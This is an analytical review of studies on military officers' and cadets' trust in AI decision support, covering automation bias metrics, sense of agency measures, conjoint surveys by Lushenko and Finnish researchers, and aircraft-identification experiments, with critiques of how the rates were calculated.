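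An officer who says "70%" every time and is right 70 times out of 100 has no gap between average confidence and accuracy, but the ratings don't show which 30 answers are wrong. It therefore helps to check whether a person is more confident when right than when wrong. *UAS Operators*, a study of decisions by people controlling drones, found that every group it tested was more confident in decisions left to the automated system than in decisions where the operator stepped in. This would not be overconfidence if the system's decisions were better by a similar margin.

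The gap between confidence and accuracy is hard to use for the decisions that matter most in a crisis. A commander who is 90% sure that a rival will back down, and is wrong, wasn't necessarily overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated person gets one in ten such predictions wrong. Measuring the gap takes many predictions with known outcomes, and a commander may face only one such crisis in a career.

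### Switching after advice

Researchers can measure trust through people's behaviour, which is harder to fake than a rating. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered a question alone, saw the AI's advice, and then could change their answer. The *switch fraction* is the number of times people changed to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times the AI disagreed with their first answer.

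When the answer is a quantity, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If an analyst estimates that a forest hides 40 vehicles, the software suggests 60, and the analyst settles on 45, the estimate has moved 5 of the 20 vehicles toward the advice, so the weight of the advice is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula doesn't work if the advice equals the first estimate, because it would require dividing by zero.

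*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reasonably counts any weight above zero as reliance, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that neither the switch fraction nor the weight of advice shows whether the reliance was appropriate. If the analyst's and the software's errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the software's advice is 0.5 when both are equally accurate and 0.8 when the software's typical error is half as large as the analyst's. An analyst who gives it 0.5 therefore relies on it the right amount in the first case but too little in the second.

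Sometimes researchers have no right answer to compare decisions with. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control course. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed again.

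The experiment is good evidence that the cadets were easy to persuade and that a robot persuaded them about as much as a human did. It can't show automation bias, because nobody can say which choice was correct. All the cadets received advice, so it also can't show how many would have changed their minds after thinking again without it.

### One officer, 100 decisions and several error rates

Even when the right answers are known, the same behaviour can look careful or reckless depending on what the researcher divides by. Two of the most useful rates are

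share of wrong advice accepted = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

share of correct contrary advice rejected = correct contrary advice rejected ÷ all correct contrary advice

Advice is "contrary" when it contradicts the person's first answer. Suppose an officer looks at 100 convoys and says whether each one carries missiles. The software then gives its own answer for each convoy, getting 80 right, and the officer makes a final choice.

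| Officer's first answer | Software's advice | Convoys | Officer's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right on all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the right answer on 12, stays wrong on 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong on all 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switches to the wrong answer on 4, stays right on 6 |

The officer ends up agreeing with wrong advice 14 times, 10 of them on convoys where the officer had already made the same mistake alone. A researcher could report any of these figures:

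| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all trials | 14 ÷ 100 | 14% |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of trials with wrong advice | 14 ÷ 20 | 70% |
| Switches to wrong advice, out of trials where advice contradicted the first answer | 4 ÷ 30 | 13% |
| Switches to wrong advice, out of trials where wrong advice contradicted the first answer | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
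| Correct contrary advice rejected, out of all trials | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Correct contrary advice rejected, out of all correct contrary advice | 8 ÷ 20 | 40% |

The officer accepted 70% of the software's mistakes. Because the software was wrong in 20% of cases, the officer went along with a mistake in 14% of all cases. Both figures are correct, so someone who wanted to alarm a defence minister could cite the first, and someone selling the software could cite the second.

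The main dispute is whether the 10 convoys where the officer and the software made the same mistake count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used the older approach, which counts such cases, and another 10 used newer measures that leave them out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also leaves them out, because agreement from the start isn't a clear sign that a person relied on the machine. But the software may still have done harm in these cases, since an officer who would have spotted the error on a second look may stop looking once a machine agrees. To measure that effect, researchers need a comparison group that takes a second look without advice.

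The officer in this example trusted the software slightly too little, so the 70% is not proof of automation bias. The officer's final answers were right 78 times (60 + 12 + 6), compared with 70 times before the advice. Following the software every time would have given 80 right answers, despite accepting 100% of the wrong advice. People who can't tell good advice from bad should follow a system that is more accurate than they are, and they will then accept all its mistakes. A high rate of accepting wrong advice is evidence of automation bias only if people would have done better by relying on the system less.

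Selective trust is just as easy to misdiagnose. The officer accepted all the advice that agreed with the first answer but only 16 of the 30 pieces that contradicted it. Some of this difference is sensible, because advice that agrees with a competent person is more likely to be correct. When the officer and the software agreed, they were right 60 times out of 70, or 86%. When they disagreed, the software was right 20 times out of 30, or 67%. Researchers therefore have to show that the person favours agreeing advice by more than its greater accuracy justifies.

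Most of these experiments also have little relevance to commanders, because participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies in the review and about a third of the studies used simulated AI. Very reliable software also makes it hard to measure how often an officer accepts wrong advice. If the software makes two mistakes in 100 trials, the share of wrong advice that one officer accepts can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

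### Asking people how much control they feel

The simplest way to measure perceived control is to ask people how much control they felt. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails without AI, by writing prompts for an AI, or by answering AI-generated questions. They reported less control when answering the questions than with either of the other methods. So AI help can lower perceived control, and the effect depends on how the user works with the AI.

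*Give Me a Choice* (2024), another civilian experiment, comes closer to the problem of choosing from a machine-made list. Participants supervised a delivery drone and had to act quickly when its battery ran low or the wind rose. In some conditions the software greyed out actions it didn't recommend, and the researchers measured how much autonomy participants felt. Researchers could run a similar test with officers, greying out "send a warning" and "wait", and ask them whether the decision still felt like their own.

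Ratings of this kind are easy to collect but vague. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) reports interviews in which military, engineering and philosophy experts treated meaningful human control as having several dimensions. A commander who answers "4 out of 5" might mean control over their own judgement, over their battalions or over the enemy's next move. Asking about each separately would be better. Officers also have a professional reason to say they were in control, whatever they felt at the time.

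### Intentional binding

Because of such problems, some psychologists measure the sense of agency (the feeling of causing something through one's own action) without asking people about it. They use *intentional binding*, the tendency for the time between a voluntary action and its effect to seem shorter than it was. For example, when a key press is followed by a tone half a second later, people tend to estimate a shorter delay if they chose to press the key than if something made their finger move.

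*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes two ways to measure how much time people perceive between an action and its effect. In the Libet clock method, people watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they acted or heard the resulting tone. This shows whether the action, the effect or both seemed to shift in time, but it is slow and doesn't suit complicated visual tasks. In interval estimation, people estimate how many milliseconds passed between the two. This is quicker, but shows only whether the gap seemed to shrink.

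*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used interval estimation with Belgian soldiers. Participants worked in pairs, and one could earn money by pressing a key that gave the other a painful electric shock, or press another key that gave no shock. In some trials they chose freely, and in others an experimenter told them which key to press. A tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and they estimated the delay. In an earlier experiment with civilians, estimates averaged 367 milliseconds after a free choice and 426 after an order. The longer estimates after orders suggest that people felt less in control of an act when someone had ordered it.

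The first study compared 38 cadets starting their training with 39 civilian students. The civilians again gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The cadets' estimates hardly differed between the two conditions, because their estimates after free choices were longer than the civilians'. By this measure, the new cadets had a weak sense of agency even when nobody was giving them orders.

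The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. The junior cadets and privates again showed no clear difference between free and ordered acts, but the senior cadets showed a difference much like the civilians'. Caspar and colleagues suggest that training people to answer for their decisions may restore the sense of agency.

That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers compared different people instead of following the same cadets over five years. The senior cadets' estimates after free choices were clearly shorter than the privates', but the difference from the junior cadets could have been chance. But the junior cadets who stayed in the military had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who left, so the result probably isn't only due to people with a strong sense of agency staying on.

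The experiment involved no AI, but it matters for studies that test AI on cadets. If new cadets score about the same on this measure whether they choose or obey, tests on them may miss a loss of agency that a more senior officer would feel.

Other researchers have used the method to study automation. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had people steer a simulated aircraft around other traffic while the computer did varying amounts of the work. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants' estimates of the delay grew longer as automation increased, a sign of weaker agency.

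Some of that loss may come from delegating at all, whether to a person or a machine. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers playing commanders ordered someone else to give the shocks, and their sense of agency fell too. A fair test of AI support should therefore compare it with support from a human staff, since commanders delegate most of the work in either case.

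Binding results can also differ from what people report. In experiments by Didion and colleagues, a computer acted on people's instructions. The participants' time estimates showed no sense of agency over the final outcome, but they still judged that they had caused it when the outcome meant something to them and their instruction had been specific. A commander might likewise conclude "I did that" by reasoning, without having had the feeling, and neither measure shows whether the commander actually had control.

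### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned officers to work with or without AI support and then asked how much control they felt. The closest work, from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, measures responsibility instead. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers play drone operators, each working both with and without AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility for their decisions at 75 on average without AI and 69 with it.

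The fall was statistically clear but small. Responsibility also isn't the same as control. A ship's captain can feel fully responsible for a collision that happened while they were asleep, and an officer following a strict order can control every detail of an attack yet feel that someone else is responsible.

The same group measured both responsibility and binding in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), where cadets worked with no AI, an aggressive one or a cautious one. Responsibility ratings fell with both AIs, but binding, the implicit measure, rose in morally difficult situations. Conclusions about the cadets' sense of control therefore depend on which measure is used.

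Most of the evidence on whether AI changes commanders' sense of control is indirect. It comes from ratings of trust, confidence or responsibility, from time estimates, and from what players say in wargames.

### What wargames can establish

A single wargame can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is or which feature of the game caused it. It can still change minds. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

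Researchers use experimental wargames to try to answer the second question. They simplify the rules, run the game many times, and change one thing, such as whether players have AI support. Unlike respondents to a conjoint survey, who choose between imagined systems with randomly varied features, players face the consequences of their earlier decisions. Rautenbach argues that this makes their behaviour more realistic. He suspects that AI may increase bias and weaken control, contrary to what its supporters assume, and wants governments to fund more of these games to find out.

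Simpler games make it easier to identify a cause but are less like a real headquarters. The number of games matters more than the number of players, because teammates influence one another. Suppose 60 officers play in 12 teams, six with AI and six without, and four of the AI teams launch a strike compared with two of the others. If AI made no difference and the six strikes were distributed among the 12 teams at random, the AI teams would still have at least four of them about 28% of the time. Players also know that nobody will die, and running more games doesn't change that.

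Wargames produce hours of talk as well as decisions. Researchers turn it into data by sorting statements into categories, such as "expects to control the enemy's response" or "questions the AI". Two people usually code the same material separately, and researchers measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

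If two coders agree on 90% of statements but would agree on 80% by chance because most statements don't mention control, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or only 0.5. In a study by Tossell and colleagues, two people coded 101 written explanations from cadets and reached a kappa of 0.87, which is high.

A high kappa shows that the two coders understood the categories in the same way, but both could still be wrong about what a player felt. A colonel who says "we can manage this" may be confident or may be calming a nervous team, and a captain who disagrees may say nothing. Researchers can detect some of these gaps between what players say and what they feel by having each player privately write down how much control they feel before and after the discussion.

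## Surveys of officers and cadets: what they say they trust

Few researchers have surveyed officers about AI. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran the most detailed American surveys. The officers he surveyed were willing to trust AI if it was accurate, killed few civilians and left a person some control. He didn't ask whether they expected AI to correct their biases or give them more control in a crisis, so some of their expectations have to be inferred from how their trust changed when the details of the system changed.

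### How a conjoint experiment works

If asked directly whether human oversight matters to them, most officers will probably say yes, because that is the respectable answer. A conjoint experiment measures this indirectly. Respondents rate several made-up systems whose features vary at random, and the researcher calculates how much each feature changed the ratings.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a conjoint experiment that he ran in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include the country's future generals and admirals. Officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Software then filled in nine features at random. One scenario might have looked like this:

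| Feature | Sample scenario | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground | Air, space |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | Strike, protection, communications relay |
| Precision | Maximum | Moderate, substantial |
| Autonomy | Human and machine share control | Manual, fully autonomous |
| Civilians killed | 20–22 | 0–2, 200–220 |
| Soldiers saved | 200–220 | 0–2, 20–22 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | Low, medium |
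| Regulation | None | American, international |
| Another country using it | China | Russia, France, Turkey, Israel, Saudi Arabia |

The officer rated their trust in this system from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), then rated eight more systems the same way. Because the features are assigned at random, the fully autonomous systems are on average as precise as the systems under shared control and kill as many civilians. If officers trust the autonomous systems less, the reason must be the autonomy itself or something they infer from it. Random assignment also produces some odd scenarios, such as a communications relay that kills civilians.

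Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. The *marginal mean*, which is the average trust across all scenarios that share a feature, was 0.68 for systems under shared control and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The *average marginal component effect* is the change in trust when one feature switches from a baseline to another value, averaged over all the other features. It was −0.09 for the switch from shared control to full autonomy.

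### What raised and lowered officers' trust

Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings, according to an earlier account that Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55 years old. These were the main effects:

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust, 0–1 scale | Effect in points on the 1–5 scale |
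|---|---|---|
| Fewest civilian deaths to most | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Moderate precision to maximum | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Medium contribution to the mission to high | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust far more than anything else. Once a system killed more than about 20 civilians, officers trusted it less however much it helped the mission. One officer wrote that they would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Trust did not clearly depend on the domain or on whether the other country also used the system. Still, some officers said they felt less confident if China had it, and one worried that China might also have found a way to counter it.

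Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but many of the averages are fairly favourable, so these officers seem more cautious than opposed. Average trust for the different platforms was about 0.65, or 3.6 out of 5, which is between neutral and trusting. Even moderately precise systems averaged 0.59. At the highest level of civilian deaths, however, the average fell below the midpoint, to 0.47.

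He also stresses international regulation, but average trust was about as high with American rules (0.66) as with international ones (0.67), and chance could easily explain the difference. Officers seem to have disliked the absence of any rules.

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Lushenko counts a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in ten, a looser threshold than the usual one in twenty. With more than 20 comparisons, about two would pass his test even if none of the features mattered. The effects of civilian deaths, precision, autonomy and international regulation pass much stricter tests, but the 0.05 rise in trust for systems that protect troops, compared with systems that carry out strikes, does not. Careless answers are less of a concern, because Lushenko showed officers one scenario twice, before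 and after the others, and their answers agreed 87% of the time.

### The war room and the battlefield

The survey scenario described a technology on a ground, air or space platform, which many officers would have pictured as a drone or a robot. It didn't mention the debates in which leaders decide whether and how to use force, yet the 2026 article presents these results as evidence about AI in such "strategic-level decision-making". *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), which first described the survey in detail, presented it as evidence about troops working with machines on the battlefield. Both publications give the same month, colleges and nine features for the survey and include several of the same officers' comments, so they report one survey and shouldn't count as two findings.

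Lushenko argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could rerun the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. He cites a study of senior British officers in support, but that study was about human augmentation (enhancing soldiers' own abilities), not AI.

His own earlier paper, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), gives a reason to doubt the argument. It describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges in the same month. He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four read about AI that differed in the level of decision (tactical or strategic) and in who oversaw it (humans or machines), and a baseline group read a version without these details. Some officers may have taken part in both experiments, so the two samples aren't necessarily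 independent.

The level of decision affected trust. Compared with the baseline group, trust was 18.8% lower when AI handled strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5% lower when it helped with strategic decisions under human oversight. Both differences were statistically significant, but only the first remained so in a second analysis. The AI under human oversight is the closest to a decision support system, so this result is more direct evidence about the war room than the conjoint experiment. It suggests that human oversight reduces officers' distrust of AI in strategy but doesn't eliminate it.

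### Supporting a system without trusting it

Lushenko also asked the five groups whether they supported the technology. They gave the most support to tactical AI under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. He calls this gap between support and trust a serious problem.

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke called this kind of fighting "minotaur warfare", after the Greek monster with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine does the thinking and humans carry out its instructions. In "centaur" warfare, a human directs the machine. The gap between support and trust mostly concerned minotaur warfare. A commander can reject advice from decision-support software, whereas a soldier in minotaur warfare takes orders from the machine, so the finding is less relevant to decision support than the article's title suggests.

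In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders keep telling them that AI will change war and that America must have it to stay ahead. If so, officers' stated support for AI may reflect the institution's opinion, while their stated distrust may reflect their own.

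A less worrying explanation is that officers distrust the technology but think it is better than the alternative. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected, whereas support is about whether to adopt it. If an automated defence misses three drones in ten and human gunners miss six in ten, an officer could reasonably distrust the automated defence and still want it. The survey can't distinguish this officer from one who wants it only because it is fashionable. In a headquarters, the first would keep checking the machine's output, while the second might stop when a superior told them to hurry.

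Officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI forced America to adopt it too tended to trust it more, but they may also have differed from other officers in many other ways. In the conjoint experiment, which randomly varied whether a rival had the system, this made no clear difference to trust. Fear of falling behind may therefore make officers want AI without making them more likely to believe it works. Officers with more education trusted AI less, which Lushenko takes as a sign that knowing more raises more questions.

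### Cadets

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, which identify more wrong targets, especially when those systems helped the mission most.

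Accepting false alarms can be sensible if someone checks each alarm before anyone fires. But a cadet who accepts them in a survey hasn't yet had to deal with 200 in a night, and may not know how quickly the checking gets worse.

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examines cadets' attitudes to different kinds of AI-enabled warfare. Lushenko's 2026 article cites it as evidence that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and that they don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. The first finding is in tension with his argument that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another.

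On the podcast, Lushenko says the research shows that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. To show that training has this effect, researchers would have to survey cadets before and after training, or compare trained and untrained groups. Sparrow is warier of the idea that older officers should defer to "digital natives". The higher trust among cadets is consistent with either of the possibilities he raises, that people who grow up with a technology understand it better or that they have stopped noticing what is wrong with it.

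### Officers outside the United States

The most useful recent survey from another country is Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered 134 students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. The respondents were 69% of those invited and generally had ten to fifteen years of service. They said how far they agreed with six statements, three of them about AI, and about two thirds also explained their answers in writing.

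One statement was about whether an officer could rely directly on an AI-made common operational picture, the shared map of where everyone is and what they are doing. Many respondents said they could if the system had passed enough tests and they understood how it worked. Some thought such a picture was often better than one made by people, but still wanted a human to interpret it. Others said they might trust it in future but not yet.

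The Finnish officers were more reluctant to let AI run limited operations and give orders to soldiers. Many wrote that a human must remain responsible for decisions about lethal force. A few would allow exceptions, arguing that a machine can give the order as well as a person can when there is practically only one thing to do. Another suggestion was that AI could command autonomous systems but not people.

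Opinions also changed during Turunen and Keinonen's study. The autumn 2025 group was markedly more opposed than earlier groups to restricting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Most of its answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that limits would only give the enemy the advantage. Lushenko's American data date from October 2023 and may be out of date, particularly because many more American headquarters have since started using such software.

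The Finnish survey can't show what causes trust, because every officer read the same statements. The officers were also told to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar, so the survey couldn't test the effect of regulation, which had a clear effect on the Americans.

Turunen and Keinonen compare their results with Galliott and Wyatt's 2019 survey of Australian military cadets about autonomous weapons. Respondents in all three countries wanted humans involved in decisions, and Turunen and Keinonen report that trust grew with understanding of how the systems work. The surveys' questions differed too much to rank the countries by how much their officers trust AI.

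### Do officers expect AI to correct their judgement?

Some Finnish officers came close to repeating the official promise that AI will bring better judgement. They wrote that AI can combine huge amounts of data and make fewer mistakes than a single human. Others who could imagine AI giving orders mentioned its rationality as well as its speed.

The American conjoint experiment offers less evidence on this point. Officers trusted precise systems more, as people with calibrated trust would, but an officer can believe that a detector is accurate without believing that it will correct their own habit of overestimating the enemy. A researcher could test this by telling some officers that the software usually agrees with experienced commanders, and others that it often catches their mistakes. Officers who want their judgement corrected should prefer the second system, while those who want reassurance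 might prefer the first.

### Does oversight improve decisions or reassure people?

In Lushenko's scenarios, officers trusted systems under shared control more than autonomous ones. They might expect a person to catch the machine's errors, but the results stated in the scenarios can't explain the extra trust. The level of autonomy was assigned at random, separately from precision, civilian deaths and contribution to the mission, so the systems under shared control performed no better, on average, than the autonomous ones.

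Accountability is one likely reason. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems that operate "without a human to hold accountable". Lushenko suggests that international oversight may appeal to officers partly because it spreads responsibility for civilian deaths, and that approval from Congress may protect commanders from blame when things go wrong. Oversight and approval can have these effects without making targeting more accurate.

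Officers may also have doubted the results described in the scenario. An experienced officer who reads that an autonomous system killed no more than two civilians might reasonably think the system was lucky and want a person to supervise it in future. In that case, they do expect oversight to improve decisions, though not the ones in the scenario.

Officers trusted manual systems less than those under shared control, but more than fully autonomous ones. Their trust therefore did not simply increase with human control. They seem to have wanted the machine's help as well as a person who could intervene.

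Shared control raised trust by 0.09 compared with full autonomy, nearly as much as the 0.11 gained by going from moderate to maximum precision. If the effects add up, officers would trust a moderately precise system with a human sharing control almost as much as a system with maximum precision acting alone. That makes sense if the human actually finds errors, but the trust has little basis if the human approves forty targets in ten minutes.

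Turunen and Keinonen argue that decision-making stays with a human when a commander chooses to use AI for a task, because that choice is itself a decision. The commander still has authority, but not necessarily actual control, and their discussion shows how easy it is to overlook the difference. A better survey would tell officers how often the human overseer changes the machine's recommendation. If officers trusted a system just as much when the overseer had never changed a recommendation, that would be strong evidence that oversight mainly reassures them.

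### Stated trust and actual decisions

Lushenko acknowledges that his survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An officer at a war college can think about a scenario undisturbed and reject an imaginary system without consequences. In a headquarters, rejecting the software may leave an officer with nothing to give a superior for an hour. Officers may also give the answers their profession expects, and today's armed forces respect both enthusiasm for new technology and insistence on human control.

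Samples of about a hundred students at two colleges can't represent the whole American military. They are still valuable because these students may soon command units that use AI, and the large effects are unlikely to be due to chance. But the results are better for comparing features than for predicting how many commanders would accept a given recommendation.

*Black Box Warfare*, an Israeli study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, gets closer to real decisions. Researchers built a replica of a targeting system in real use and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians, and less aversion when the system explained its recommendations. Similarly, the Americans' trust fell sharply as civilian deaths rose, and the Finns wanted to understand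 how a system reached its results. But the Israeli participants knew that nobody would die, so the study can't show how they would use the system in a war.

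## Experiments on identifying and striking targets

In experiments on targeting, participants see an aircraft, a stranger or a proposed strike, get advice from software, and make a decision, whereas officers in surveys judge a system they have to imagine. The military participants mostly didn't defer to the software. West Point cadets seldom followed its mistaken advice, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve the strikes it proposed, and labels on a screen made no detectable difference to when Australian trainees opened fire. Yet in an earlier study with a robot adviser, people often changed their minds about who was an enemy when the robot disagreed. These results conflict partly because the tasks differed and partly because of how researchers counted responses.

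### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, a thousand each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the last five rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

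After participants gave their first answer, an AI or a human analyst usually suggested one, and participants could switch. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and could not change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied the source of the advice, whether the advice was right, and a sentence about the adviser's record. Some participants read that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while others read that it was still undergoing both.

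The advice was right about half the time, regardless of the claim in the sentence. Since there were only two possible answers, it was no better than guessing. Participants could not easily discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds, and many had no firm opinion of their own. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance.

Horowitz and Kahn studied how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it. Each participant's score combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of switching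 after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

This curve measures reliance rather than automation bias, because it includes switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. The share of switches that corrected a mistake is a better measure of judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn found that this share was about half for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. So knowing about AI may help people tell when to follow its advice, even if they follow it less often.

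The right-hand end of the curve is also less certain than the rest, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The statistical model included the score and its square, so its curve could have only one bend. But the simple averages show a similar hump, with a peak near the average score, about a quarter of the way up the range.

The peak switching rate of 25% understates how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them, because it is a share of all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the first answer. Random advice about a choice between two answers contradicts the first answer about half the time. If nearly all the switches came in those rounds, people at the peak switched in roughly half of them.

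People also switched more when they had reason to doubt themselves. After AI advice, they changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny course bonus for taking part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

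Their main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. But the paper also contains a statistical model that puts the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, about twice as high. The two pairs of figures describe the same kind of mistake but divide it by different totals:

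| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a wrong answer after AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| All easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Switches as a share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Estimate from the statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower rates include trials in which the AI was right, so there was no mistake to follow. The model leaves those trials out. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background, which may be why its estimates differ slightly from the simple division. The higher rates are the better guide to how often people follow the AI's mistakes. They are quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians.

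Even the higher pair doesn't account for the fact that only a person whose first answer was right can switch to a wrong one. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If each group was as accurate in the easier timed rounds as in practice, wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer about 199 times among the cadets and 414 times among the civilians. The cadets would then have switched in about 10% of those cases and the civilians in about 35%. These are rough estimates, because the timed rounds were harder than practice, but they suggest that the gap between the groups was wider than either published pair implies.

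### Agreement counted as aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that "algorithm aversion" occurred in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more open to good advice. A check of the sample sizes, which is not in their paper, suggests that the figures can't support these conclusions.

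The paper describes picking out cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But there were 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice:

236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524

The paper reports 516 trials, so it must have included nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. Counting only contradictions would have given about 262. The reported civilian total of 1,592 is also close to the 1,560 expected if nearly all those rounds were included.

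About half of the 516 trials, or 258, had correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count 229 trials as aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected 89% of the good advice they received. That isn't credible, because the cadets were usually right before they got any advice. The figure is probably so high because the paper defines following advice as switching to it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

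Even if the cadets had guessed every first answer, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 129 times. At their practice accuracy, it would have done so about 59 times. So in roughly 100 to 170 of the 229 cases of "aversion", the cadet and the AI probably agreed and were both right.

This also explains why cadets and civilians had almost the same rate. On this measure, any group that seldom changes its answers will score a little under 50%, whether its members distrust AI or can just identify the aircraft without help. The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of algorithm aversion. The comparison of automation bias doesn't have this problem, because participants can switch to a wrong answer only when the AI contradicted a right one.

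### Being told that a system has been tested

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference (6.5% and 6.1%). The young civilians changed their answers about equally often under both descriptions of the testing (11.7% and 11.4%).

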